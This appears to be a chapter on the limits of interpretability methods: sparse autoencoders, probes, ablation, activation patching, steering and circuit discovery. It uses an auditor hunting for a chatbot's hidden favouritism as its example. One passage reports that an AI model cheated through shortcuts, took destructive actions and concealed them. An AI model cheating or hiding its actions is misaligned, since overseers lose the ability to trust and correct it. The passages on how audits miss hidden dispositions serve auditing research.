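The true features of a real model are unknown, so it is hard to tell how many an autoencoder has missed. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) therefore tested four types of autoencoder on synthetic data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, about 20 of them active at a time. Some features were common and others very rare, as in real text. All four types accounted for about 71% of the variance in the activations, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and TopK, the best, recovered 43%. The recovered features were almost all among the most common.

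This is a serious problem when looking for a disposition toward one person or company, since most people and companies come up rarely. The percentages may not carry over to real networks, which may be easier for an autoencoder than random directions at such a high density. But the bias toward common features probably does carry over, because learning a feature that is almost never needed improves an autoencoder's reconstruction very little.

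Leask and colleagues also found gaps in autoencoders trained on a real model. They inserted features from a larger autoencoder for GPT-2 into a smaller one. Some duplicated information the smaller autoencoder already had and made its reconstruction worse. Others improved the reconstruction, so they must have carried information the smaller autoencoder lacked.

Larger autoencoders can introduce a different error by combining properties that the network represents separately. For example, a network might represent three colours and three shapes using six directions. An autoencoder with six features would need two of them to represent a blue square, but one with nine could have a feature for each combination and need only one. The sparsity penalty therefore favours the combined features, even though the network has no separate "blue square" direction.

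Leask and colleagues tested for this by training a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first. A feature for Einstein broke down into parts including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". So finding a single Einstein direction doesn't establish that the network has a single Einstein component. The network may represent him as a combination of more general properties, and the autoencoder may have given that combination its own direction because it was trained to use fewer features.

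Even a genuine feature for a target may be an unreliable detector, because a more specific feature can activate in its place in some cases. Researchers call this *feature absorption*. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature for words that start with S, which does not activate on "short" because a separate feature for that word does. Similarly, a feature for a company might not activate whenever the text names the company's best-known laptop, and an auditor who monitored only that feature would miss the cases that matter most to sales.

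The usual quality checks may not catch these faults. Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders while holding either their directions or the patterns that activate those directions at or near random values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normal ones, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 on a test of how well researchers could edit specific facts. In one version, the directions could still move up to 37 degrees from their random starting points, which leaves considerable room for learning, but checks that barely distinguish the two kinds of autoencoder are still weak. Testing whether features reappear across training runs may be a better check. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing, the features could still score well for interpretability, but very few of them reappeared across runs.

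High average scores can also hide problems in the features that contribute most to the activations. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) examined hundreds of autoencoders and found that these features were harder to interpret than the rest and more often duplicated one another. In a typical autoencoder, the ten most frequently active features, out of thousands, supplied about 8% of the total activation on an input.

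The features are still useful. If a feature for a company reappears across runs and passes a test of its causal role, that is good evidence that the model represents the company along that direction. But the evidence doesn't support inferring that the network has one component for the company from the fact that the autoencoder has one feature for it.

### Targets that lie on a curve

Some contents can be well localised in a plane but not along any single direction. Suppose a network represents a lamp's bearing θ as a point on a circle, (cos θ, sin θ). The first coordinate is ½ whether the lamp is 60 degrees to the left or 60 degrees to the right, so a system that used only that coordinate could not tell which way to turn. Any other single direction also gives the same reading for some pair of bearings.

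Language models contain many structures like this. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found the days of the week arranged in a loop in a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, and colours on a curved surface, with similar colours close together. When they moved the activations smoothly from one value to the next, the model's outputs changed smoothly too, so the curves affect what the model does.

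In principle, an autoencoder could represent such a curve with one small group of features that are always active together. The autoencoders that Bhalla and colleagues tested instead spread each curve over many partly redundant features, each active on its own stretch. For the years, some features tracked the decade and others tracked the final digit, which made them active once every ten years. Anyone inspecting one of these features alone would have little idea that it was part of a representation of time.

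Bhalla and colleagues think this also explains why features differ between runs, since a curve can be cut into pieces in many equally good ways. They had some success reassembling the pieces by looking for features that tend to be active together or to exclude one another. This method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, although they regard it as a workaround.

### Does everything a network does go through features?

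In 2024 Lewis Smith, then working on sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind, argued that his field was treating two claims as one. The weak claim is that networks represent some things as directions, and the strong claim is that everything a network represents or computes with is a direction. Smith thought there was good evidence for the weak claim, but that finding many directions did little to support the strong one. Barez and colleagues draw the same distinction and similarly call the idea of linear features a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

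Researchers often also assume that each direction has one meaning a human could understand. Together with the strong claim, this assumption gives what Smith called the *strong feature hypothesis*, according to which a long enough list of features would completely describe a model. If so, an auditor could rule out a disposition by searching the list.

Part of Smith's case concerns what counts as a single meaning. "Dog" could be a simple concept or a compound of all the breeds. If "greyhound" is simple too, a catalogue could go on dividing concepts until it had one entry for every example the model had ever seen. Some directions might also have no meaning in terms of the text. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, and a network might well devote a direction to something similar. Nobody could interpret that direction by looking at the passages that activate it, because its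 meaning comes from its role in the computation.

Smith's more fundamental objection draws on Dennett and applies the lesson of the chess program to neural networks. If a player chooses moves by consulting a mental picture of the board, we still have to explain how they use that picture to choose a move. At some point, the explanation must end in processes that do the right thing without consulting a further representation. Likewise, saying that a model recognises Arabic "with an Arabic feature" mostly postpones the question of how it does so. Smith's example of a disposition without a corresponding representation is AlphaZero, a chess program that combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. If it prefers one move to another because of a search 200 moves deep, something inside it records which move it chose, but there may be no state that represents the reason.

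The regress argument is sound, but it applies to only half of the strong claim. It shows that a network can't do everything by consulting representations. It doesn't settle whether everything a network represents is a direction, with the weights accounting for the rest of what the network does. Evidence such as the curved representations is more relevant to that question.

One person replied to Smith that no existing technique could show whether the strong claim was false or was true of features that humans cannot interpret. Smith answered that a structure would count against the claim if it clearly did something in the network but didn't break down into independent directions, and gave the circular representations of weekdays as an example. He added that someone could always rescue the hypothesis by defining "feature" more vaguely. Barez and colleagues now define a feature as any suitable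 geometric structure in the activations, which includes circles. This is reasonable as terminology, but it makes "everything is carried by features" much less useful for deciding where to look.

Another reply asked whether a transformer's perceptrons were already an obvious counterexample, since they apply nonlinear functions. Smith agreed that this was the most straightforward interpretation. Defenders of the strong claim can reply that a perceptron takes in and puts out directions and that anything else it does is noise, but Smith thought researchers should have been much more suspicious of this idea. A third person gave a reason to expect directions in many cases. To make a yes-or-no decision, a network has to divide its activation space with a boundary, and if the boundary is flat, one direction is perpendicular to it. This argument is most convincing for contents the network uses to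 make a simple choice. A model that either recommends a company's product or doesn't may be making such a choice at the last step, but the considerations that feed into it could be represented in any form.

Smith later thought he should have been more confident that the strong feature hypothesis was wrong. He was less sure about the version that drops the assumption of a single meaning, but remained sceptical of it.

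One reader concluded that the goals of AI agents may well be tacit, meaning that nothing inside the agent represents them. Smith had compared such goals to the way an animal's many separate behaviours together promote its reproduction, although nothing in the animal represents that aim. A chatbot could be a mixed case, with a stable, easily found direction for a company but a tendency to favour that company that comes from hundreds of small effects on how it ranks products, words comparisons and chooses which drawbacks to mention. A catalogue of the chatbot's features would then include the company but not the favouritism.

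## How do researchers locate a behaviour, and what does a located effect prove?

An auditor who suspects that a chatbot favours a company called Northstar can read the network's activations, remove some of them, replace some with activations from another run, or add a vector to them. Any of these methods might lead her to a particular layer or direction. But a place where information about Northstar is *readable* need not be *necessary* for the favouritism, and a necessary component need not be *sufficient* to produce it. She may also be able to produce the favouritism by changing a component that the model does not normally *use* for that purpose.

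### Probes and gradients

A probe shows only that information can be read from a model's activations. If a probe on layer 20 can distinguish prompts about Northstar from prompts about its rivals, the activations there differ between the two groups, but not necessarily because of the company. Suppose all the Northstar prompts in its training data are about laptops and all the others are about phones. A probe that detected laptops would score 100% on that data. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) warns that researchers have to choose a probe's data carefully.

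*Gradient-based attribution* estimates how much each activation contributes to the output. Let *m* be the chatbot's preference for the Northstar laptop over a rival's, measured as the difference between their *logits*, the raw scores that a language model gives to possible next tokens. The gradient ∂m/∂a is the rate at which *m* changes when an activation *a* changes very slightly. The estimated contribution of *a*, compared with setting it to zero, is

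a × ∂m/∂a.

For a unit with an activation of 3 and a gradient of 0.5, the product is 1.5. One backward pass gives the gradient for every unit, so researchers can rank all the units with little compute and then test the highest-ranked ones.

A gradient-based estimate of a unit's effect assumes that the effect grows in proportion to the change in the unit's activation. Suppose two units have activations *a* and *b*, both equal to 1, and *m* is the smaller of *a* + *b* and 1. A small change to either activation leaves *m* at 1, so both gradients are zero and the estimated effect of each unit is zero. But setting both activations to 0 would reduce *m* to 0.

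The estimates can still be good. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared gradient scores for blocks of ten layers with the results of actual interventions and found rank correlations of 0.90 in one model and 0.98 in another. A high score is a good reason to test a component, but it only predicts what an intervention would do.

### What it means to remove a component

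If removing a component makes the favouritism disappear, the favouritism depended on that component, given the rest of the network. To remove a component, the auditor has to replace its activation with another value. *Zero ablation* sets the activation to zero, *mean ablation* sets it to its average over many prompts, and *resampling* sets it to its value on another prompt.

These choices can amount to very different interventions. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place them on a single scale. They studied models that judge whether statements are true, using pairs of statements that differ in one detail. If *c* is the midpoint between a neuron's activations on the true and the false statement, Δ is the false activation minus the true one, and *v* is the replacement value, then the "dose" for the true statement is

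λ = 2(c − v) / Δ.

Suppose the neuron's activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, so *c* is 4 and Δ is −4. Leaving the activation at 6 gives a dose of 1. Replacing it with 4 gives a dose of 0, which removes the difference between true and false, and replacing it with 2 gives −1, which swaps them. Zero ablation gives −2, so it pushes the activation twice as far from the midpoint as the false statement does, rather than erasing the neuron's information about truth.

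Zero ablation can also pick out neurons unrelated to the content of a question. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gave a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, two-option questions about capital cities. Zeroing 12 selected neurons reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The selected neurons had a similar effect on rephrased questions and on new ones, so the localisation succeeded by the usual standards.

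But when Yavuz gave the same neurons the values they had on *other* capital questions, the preference hardly changed. The neurons' activations were nearly constant. A typical activation had a size of about 2.5 and varied by about 0.1 between questions. The model needed this steady input, but nothing suggested that the input carried information about Paris or any other city. A comparison with random neurons could not have revealed this. An auditor who zeroed a group like this in the chatbot might see the favouritism weaken and wrongly conclude that she had located it.

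### Copying activations between runs

*Activation patching* avoids part of this problem by using only values that the network itself produces. The researcher runs the model on one prompt, saves some activations, and writes them into a run on another prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the choice of prompts determines what the method can find. Patching between "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" finds components that deal with the landmark. Patching between the Colosseum sentence and its Italian translation finds components that deal with the language. To look for the chatbot's favouritism, the auditor would need prompts that differ only in the company they mention.

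One of the two runs, the *clean* run, shows the behaviour, and the other, the *corrupted* run, does not. Copying clean activations into the corrupted run tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying corrupted activations into the clean run tests whether the clean ones were necessary. In either case, a common score is

R = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted),

where each term is the model's output in that run, such as the probability of a certain answer. R is 1 if the patched run behaves like the clean one and 0 if it behaves like the corrupted one. In an example from Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, a model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 as the location of the Space Needle, and 0.001 after the researchers add random noise to the words "The Space Needle". If restoring one layer's activations raised the probability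 to 0.5, R would be 0.499 / 0.922, or about 0.54.

R also depends on the unit of measurement. Adding 2 to an answer's logit multiplies its odds by about 7.4, which can raise its probability from 0.1% to 0.7% in one prompt and from 27% to 73% in another. The same contribution therefore looks much larger in the second prompt when measured in probabilities. Heimersheim and Nanda usually prefer differences between logits for this reason, but they caution that such a difference can improve merely because a patch has damaged the model and made the wrong answer less likely.

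Even a component with an R of 1 may perform only a small part of the computation. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the combination into the answer. Restoring the neuron's output alone restores the answer, because that output already reflects the earlier steps. Copying a model's entire last internal state before the output likewise always gives an R of 1, whatever the behaviour and wherever the model computed it.

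### Two circuits that defeat a one-at-a-time search

Suppose the chatbot has two components, A and B, that are active when a prompt mentions Northstar and inactive when it mentions a rival. In one version, either component alone is enough to make the chatbot recommend Northstar. In the other, the chatbot recommends Northstar only if both are active. The table gives R for each intervention.

| Intervention | Either component is enough | Both components are needed |
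|---|---|---|
| Remove one component from the clean run | 1 | 0 |
| Remove both from the clean run | 0 | 0 |
| Restore one component in the corrupted run | 1 | 0 |
| Restore both in the corrupted run | 1 | 1 |

If either A or B is enough to produce the recommendation, removing one leaves the other to produce it. An auditor who ablates one component at a time therefore sees no effect, even though two small, separable components produce the favouritism. Restoring them one at a time would reveal both. But if she stopped at the first success, she might think A was the only location, delete it, and see no change in what the chatbot recommends.

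If the favouritism requires both A and B, a search that restores one component at a time will find neither sufficient, because the chatbot doesn't recommend Northstar when A is restored and B is still inactive. Ablation finds both, but it would be a mistake to call either one *the* favouritism, since neither produces it alone.

Searching in both directions finds both of these circuits but misses some mixtures of them. Testing groups of components soon becomes impractical, because a network with 1,000 components has 499,500 pairs and over 166 million triples.

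Yavuz limited the search to 12 neurons, few enough to test all 4,096 subsets. Three small language models answered questions with an intermediate step, such as one about *The Lion King* that requires identifying Simba before reaching the answer, Scar. Yavuz gave the 12 neurons the values they had when the model was asked only for the film's main character. Across the three models, this made the intermediate answer more likely than the right one in 28 of 32 cases, while doing the same with 12 random neurons never did.

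In 17 of those 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. This was more common when the model was less sure of the right answer (13 of 15 cases, against 4 of 13 when it was more confident), although Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the data. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that changed the answer had 4 neurons in one model and 8 in another. Saying that "these 12 neurons" change a behaviour can therefore be correct but misleading about where the behaviour is located.

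### Self-repair

Ablation can also underestimate a component's effect because other parts of the network may compensate for its removal. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, this restored about 70% of what the model had lost. Measuring only the final output would therefore have shown only about 30% of the ablated layer's effect.

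Some of this "self-repair" is a by-product of normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before later parts of the model use it. In a simplified case, the stream is (3, 4), and rescaling it to length 1 gives (0.6, 0.8). If we ablate the component that produced the 4, the stream becomes (3, 0), which rescales to (1, 0). The other component's contribution has grown from 0.6 to 1, although its output is still 3. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) estimates that this effect can make up for around 30% of an attention head's direct effect on average, but also describes self-repair as noisy.

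Ahmad and colleagues attribute much of the rest to components that always counteract a signal. Suppose a core component adds 10 to the model's preference for an answer, a later component subtracts 0.6 for every unit the core adds, and everything else adds 5. The preference is then 10 − 6 + 5 = 9. If we remove the core, the later component subtracts nothing, and the preference is 5. It has fallen by only 4, as if something had replaced 6 of the missing 10.

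Researchers tested this in four language models by varying the dose. In each model, one or two neurons (the core) carried slightly more than half of the true-or-false judgement. A backup component should do nothing until the signal drops below some level, but a component that constantly opposes the core should change in proportion to the dose. Of 81 later components that the core could affect, 68 responded measurably in proportion to the dose, and 52 of those opposed the core. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the responses to other doses fairly well. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they examined.

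These results cover one kind of judgement and one well-studied circuit in GPT-2, where seven of the ten testable attention heads behaved the same way. Genuine backups may exist elsewhere. The difference matters because an auditor can detect a counterweight while the model is intact, but a backup may show no sign of its role until she has removed something else.

### When a part does more than the whole

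Since a target may be represented along a direction rather than in a unit, researchers often patch only one direction in the activations. One popular method, distributed alignment search, uses training to find the direction that changes the model's output in the desired way when patched. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that this method can find a direction the model does not use.

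Their simplest example is a network that copies its input *x* to its output through three hidden units. The units have the activations (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit carries the input but has no connection to the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero, so only the third does the copying.

We can now run the network on 1 and patch in activations from its run on 5. Patching the third unit changes (1, 0, 1) to (1, 0, 5), and the output becomes 5. We get the same output by patching the direction halfway between the first two units, (1/√2, 1/√2, 0). The two runs differ by 4/√2 along this direction, and adding that much of it to the activations gives (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The difference between the runs comes from the first unit, which doesn't affect the output, but the patch also activates the second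 unit, which is normally 0 and does affect it.

The same thing can happen in a language model. If a sentence introduces Mary and John and stops just before naming the person John gave a drink to, GPT-2 fills in "Mary", partly by tracking which name came first. Makelov and colleagues measured how much of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed. Patching the entire hidden layer of one perceptron strengthened the preference by 8%, but patching a single trained direction in that layer removed 46.7% of it. When they took out the part of the direction that had no connection to the rest of the model, the patch removed only 13.5%. A direction the model used should have kept most of its effect. A direction in the residual stream did so in a comparable check, going from 140.7% to 127.5%.

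Other researchers disputed that the perceptron direction was an illusion, and argued that an explanation is sufficient if it lets us predict and control a model. The three-unit network partly supports them, because Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that if we rotate its hidden layer, the "illusory" direction can take the place of the "real" one. But in a transformer, such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components, so the distinction is harder to dismiss.

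Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, offer a more general test that compares any learned direction with a patch of the whole state at the same place. They prove that if we divide a state into directions at right angles, the effects of patching each one separately add up to approximately the effect of patching the whole state. In the three-unit network the sum is exact. Patching the whole state raises the output by 4, from 1 to 5. The third unit contributes +4 and the illusory direction +4, while the direction at right angles to both, (1/√2, −1/√2, 0), contributes −4. So patching part of a state can have a larger effect than patching all of it only if patching another part has an opposite effect.

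Training can favour such parts because it rewards larger effects. In a sentiment task with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a direction trained in the usual way moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input did. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed the training objective to match the effect of replacing the entire input, the learned directions came close to that effect across fourteen models. By this standard, the effect of even the successful residual-stream direction in GPT-2 looks somewhat inflated, since patching the full stream at that point removed only 123.6% of the preference.

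To show that the chatbot uses a direction to favour Northstar, the auditor would therefore need more than a large effect. Without any intervention, the activation along that direction should differ between prompts about Northstar and prompts about rivals. Patching in those values should change the recommendation, and the change should not depend on a part of the direction that is disconnected from the output. The effect should also be no larger than the effect of patching the whole state.

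### Does finding a fact show where to edit it?

If a fact is stored in a certain layer, that layer seems the obvious place to change it. In 2022, researchers used *causal tracing*, the procedure in the Space Needle example, to choose which layers to edit with a method called ROME. ROME worked well, and many people took its success as confirmation that the facts were stored in the layers identified by tracing.

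Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing predicts where an edit will work best, using 652 facts that the model GPT-J knew. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in how well an edit worked, and adding the tracing result for each fact raised this to 94.8%. With other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation. ROME could change a fact by editing an early layer even when tracing located the fact in a much later one. The researchers suggested that an edit in one layer can override information from other layers, and concluded that finding where a model carries a fact is a different question from finding where best to change it.

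Makelov and colleagues proposed an explanation for this result. They showed that a ROME-style edit is roughly equivalent to patching a single direction, so it can succeed in a layer that doesn't store the fact by activating a normally inactive pathway there.

*KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that causal tracing placed the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris at layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on how the prompt was worded. A measurement that varies this much could hardly predict the best layer to edit, even if each fact did have a fixed location. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* studied two models that fill in missing tokens instead of writing from left to right. The correlation across layers between tracing scores and editing success was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, because edits to Dream worked in many layers where tracing found little. The result from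 GPT-J therefore doesn't hold for every model, but researchers still can't assume that a traced location is the right place to edit without testing it.

The reverse inference, from a successful edit to a location, is even weaker. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, repeated an experiment in which researchers had used probes to pick 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads and made its answers more truthful by adding a vector to each. With the original vectors, the 16 chosen heads worked much better than random ones. Wang and Veitch then used training to find the best possible edit for each set of heads. With these edits, 16 random heads often worked as well as the chosen ones, and both did about as well as fine-tuning that wasn't restricted to particular heads. They also tested 24 random heads one at a time and found five that were each enough on their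 own, none of which had scored well on the probes.

A strong enough edit can evidently put a behaviour in a place where it wasn't before. If the auditor makes the chatbot impartial by editing one attention head, she has found one place from which she can control the favouritism, but there may be many others.

### Steering with a proxy

Steering adds a chosen vector to the activations while the model runs. If the behaviour changes, some later computation is sensitive to that vector. But the vector may work only because it overlaps with the direction that drives the behaviour.

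Suppose a behaviour depends only on the horizontal coordinate of a two-dimensional state, and a researcher steers along the direction (0.8, 0.6). Steering by 5 units moves the state by (4, 3), which has 80% of the effect of steering by 5 units along the horizontal axis. If the researcher then uses the same direction as a monitor and the model enters the state (3, −4), the behaviour will be strongly active, but the monitor will read 0.8 × 3 − 0.6 × 4 = 0.

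Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, raises this possibility about the "emotion vectors" that Anthropic reported in its Claude models. Researchers had used stories about 171 human emotions to find a direction for each one in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Steering along these directions changed what the model did. In a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, the "desperation" reading rose while the model was failing at a task and dropped once it found a shortcut, even when the shortcut was cheating.

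On one interpretation, the model has a state that works like desperation and causes it to cheat. Peiris suggests another interpretation, in which the model represents its *situation*, such as having few options left, and this representation drives its behaviour. People often describe such situations in emotional language, so a direction extracted from emotional stories would overlap with the direction that represents the situation. Steering would then work to the extent that the two directions overlap.

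Some of the results fit this alternative well. Vectors for negative emotions such as paranoia made Mythos Preview less likely to take destructive actions, but so did a vector for perfectionism, which is a personality trait. Both kinds of vector might make the model treat its situation as one that calls for care. Peiris also notes that steering Sonnet 4.5 toward desperation made it cheat more without making its writing sound desperate. This is weaker evidence for the alternative, since a state can influence what a system does without affecting its tone.

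Peiris proposes tests that could separate the two interpretations. Anthropic had used sparse autoencoder features to analyse episodes in which Mythos Preview concealed its actions, but had not reported emotion readings for them. If the emotion readings stayed flat while the concealment features were strongly active, whatever drove the concealment would lie outside the emotion directions. In the cheating episodes, if features for cheating become active before desperation rises, desperation is unlikely to be the cause.

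The auditor's Northstar direction could be a proxy too. If Northstar sells mostly expensive laptops, the direction might represent expensive electronics. Subtracting it would reduce recommendations of Northstar's laptops in her tests, but it would also affect recommendations of rivals' expensive products, and it might not affect recommendations of Northstar's cheap phones. Testing those products separately would show whether the direction represents Northstar or expensive electronics.

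### More than one correct explanation

Suppose the auditor avoids all these errors and finds a *circuit*, a set of components and connections that reproduces the favouritism on its own. Another circuit might reproduce it equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), using networks small enough to search completely. One network had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. It contained 85 different sub-networks that each computed XOR perfectly. On average, each sub-network had about 536 consistent interpretations in terms of logic gates.

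They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two possible algorithms for XOR and looking for places where the network might implement them. They found 159 ways to fit the algorithms to the network, including some for each algorithm, and all of them passed the standard causal test perfectly. Larger networks generally had more explanations. Networks that had learned several tasks at once had fewer, perhaps because they had less spare capacity, so the numbers for a toy network may not apply to a language model.

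Automated searches of language models have produced different circuits for the same behaviour. The method in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) starts at the output, patches each incoming connection, keeps those that affect the output and works backwards. If components A and B are each enough to produce a recommendation, a search that tests A first will discard it, because B still works, and then keep B. Testing B first will leave A instead. The two circuits have no component in common, even though they come from the same mechanism in the same network.

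Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found something similar in five Pythia language models that had to copy a token from earlier in a sequence. Searches with common and rare tokens gave different circuits, but the differences came from the search rather than from separate mechanisms in the models. Circuits found with rare tokens also worked on common ones and vice versa, and even repeated searches with the same kind of token gave different circuits. In all but the smallest model, a core that most of the circuits shared was enough for at least 99% of the performance.

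*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that circuits produced by different but defensible choices of analysis were not functionally interchangeable. Researchers therefore have to run each circuit on the other's inputs to test whether the two do the same job.

An auditor who only wants to predict the model's recommendations can reasonably accept an explanation that isn't unique, since any of the correct circuits would do. But to remove the favouritism, she has to disable every route that can produce it.

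### What a failed search shows

Suppose the auditor ablates every attention head and every perceptron, one at a time, and the chatbot still favours Northstar. She has learned that none of them is individually necessary for the favouritism on the prompts she tried, or at least that none has an effect large enough for her to detect. She can't conclude that the favouritism is distributed, because she would get the same result if two components were each sufficient for it, or if many heads each contributed a little to a single direction in the residual stream. She also can't conclude that the chatbot has no representation of Northstar, since she hasn't tested whether anything inside it carries information about Northstar.

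A researcher who fails to locate a mechanism could make that result more informative by checking that her method can find one. Makou and colleagues did this when their tests found no separate mechanisms for common and rare tokens. They trained small transformers to follow two different rules, confirmed by ablation that the rules depended on different components, and showed that their method detected the difference. They also calculated that their main test could not reliably detect an accuracy advantage smaller than 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model.

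The auditor could similarly train copies of the chatbot to favour an invented company, some through a single component and others through two redundant ones. If her search found the single component but missed the redundant pair, her failed search of the original chatbot would have ruled out favouritism that works through a single component, but redundant components might still produce it.

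## What has been found inside agents that navigate to a target?

Targets are easier to study in a maze than in a chatbot, because researchers can move the target and watch where the agent goes. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) did this in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, using a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to steer a mouse to cheese. The network receives a picture of the whole maze and chooses one step at a time. During training, the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 squares at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it, sometimes heads for the top-right corner and sometimes reaches neither.

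Mini and colleagues examined 5,239 runs in which the routes to the cheese and the corner separated at a fork. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, and a formula based on three distances predicted the outcome correctly 82.4% of the time. The mouse was more likely to reach the cheese when the cheese was fewer steps from the fork, closer to the fork in a straight line, or closer to the corner. Straight-line distance to the fork doesn't affect how far the mouse has to walk, but it still helped predict the outcome after the researchers accounted for the number of steps. The mouse's disposition to seek cheese therefore seems to depend partly on how near the cheese looks in the picture.

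### Eleven channels that track the cheese

The network has a layer with 128 channels about halfway through. Each channel is a 16 × 16 grid of activations laid out like the maze, which makes 32,768 activations in all. Mini and colleagues looked through the channels and found eleven whose positive activations followed the cheese when it was moved.

To test whether the network used this information, they replaced the activations in the eleven channels with those from a different maze. If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, the replacement should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. Across 200 mazes, the replacement changed the most likely move at the fork in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

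The 11% suggests that the channels also carry information besides the position of the cheese. The effect of this other information looks larger on a broader measure. Averaged over every open square in 30 mazes, the replacement changed the probabilities of the mouse's moves by 1.26% when the cheese was in a random place and by 0.88% when it was in the same place. For eleven randomly chosen channels, the figures were 0.54% and 0.60%. The channels do not carry only the cheese's position, even though the average includes many squares where the cheese matters little, and Mini and colleagues may have picked channels that affect behaviour more than most for other reasons too.

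The researchers could also redirect the mouse by hand. Setting a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5 often sent it to the corresponding part of the maze, even when the real cheese was somewhere else. They scored such edits by the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves on the direct path to the chosen square. If a path has two moves with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, for example, the score is √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. In 13 × 13 mazes without cheese, editing one activation gave an average score of 0.647, and editing one in each of the eleven channels gave 0.695. (These are not success rates. A mouse that took each correct step with probability 0.647 would complete a ten-step path without a mistake about 1% of the time.)

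Putting real cheese on the chosen square worked better than either edit, so Mini and colleagues infer that the network has other cheese-seeking mechanisms that they did not find. They are probably right, but the comparison favours the real cheese, which produces a natural pattern of activations across the channels, while the edit produces an isolated spike. Later layers might respond less to a spike even if they got all their information about cheese from these channels. Copying in activations from another maze avoids this problem. But to work out how much of the cheese's influence passes through the eleven channels, we would also need to know how often moving the real cheese changes the move at the fork.

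### Where is the attraction to cheese?

Mini and colleagues describe what they found as circuits for a goal. Their edits show that the network uses the channels to determine where to go. But a network that avoided cheese could use the same channels, just as two carts could store the same bearing and steer in opposite directions. The experiments are therefore better evidence of where the network represents its target than of what makes it approach the target rather than avoid it.

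In another experiment, they ran the network on a maze with cheese and on the same maze without it, and called the difference in activations the "cheese vector". Subtracting this vector while the mouse moved around made it much less likely to turn toward the cheese at the fork. But a vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. An edit that removed the attraction to cheese should work wherever the cheese is, so the vector does not seem to locate the attitude. Subtracting it mostly had the same effect as hiding the cheese, although in a few mazes the mouse behaved differently.

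The network presumably converts the cheese's position into a choice of movement in its later layers, which have to combine that position with the layout of the walls. Nobody has shown that a separable part of those layers does this.

### Does the network need to represent the corner?

Turner, who supervised the project, also tried the cheese vector on other networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained, which differed in where the cheese could appear during training. The vector worked on every network that went out of its way for cheese, but not on the one trained with cheese always in the top-right square. That network ignores cheese and goes to the corner, which had always been enough to earn the reward.

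The top-right corner is a second target for the network that Mini and colleagues studied. Turner made a "top-right vector" by opening a path to the extreme top right of a maze and subtracting the activations for the original maze from those for the altered one. Adding this vector drew the mouse to the corner in many mazes, including some where it would otherwise have stopped short, but subtracting it had almost no effect. Subtracting the cheese vector worked, but adding it did nothing. Turner could not explain either failure.

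One possible explanation is that both vectors describe what is in the maze. Adding the cheese vector to a maze that already contains cheese would then supply no new information, and subtracting the top-right vector would remove a path that was not there. On this account, the top-right vector represents an open path near the corner, and adding it attracts the mouse because the network already tends to go that way. Mini and colleagues suggest instead that the network tracks how much priority to give the corner, and that the vector raises this priority. Such a representation would be much closer to a localised attitude, but they offer this only as a hypothesis.

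It isn't clear whether the vector represents a location or a preferred direction. When Turner took it from one maze and added it in another, the mouse seemed to go up and then right without quite reaching the corner, which looks more like a direction. But a vector from a small maze led the mouse competently to the middle of a large one, as if it represented a location. Each result comes from a single pair of mazes.

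Researchers have not found channels that track the corner as the eleven channels track the cheese, and there may be none. The cheese moves from maze to maze, so a network that seeks it needs some activation that changes with its position. The corner of the picture never moves, so training can build its position into the weights without any activation representing it. The network still has to use information about the walls, because the way to the top right often leads left or down first. But it could use that information to find the way there without representing the corner itself, much as Cummins's directions lead to his house without containing his address.

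### An agent that plans its route

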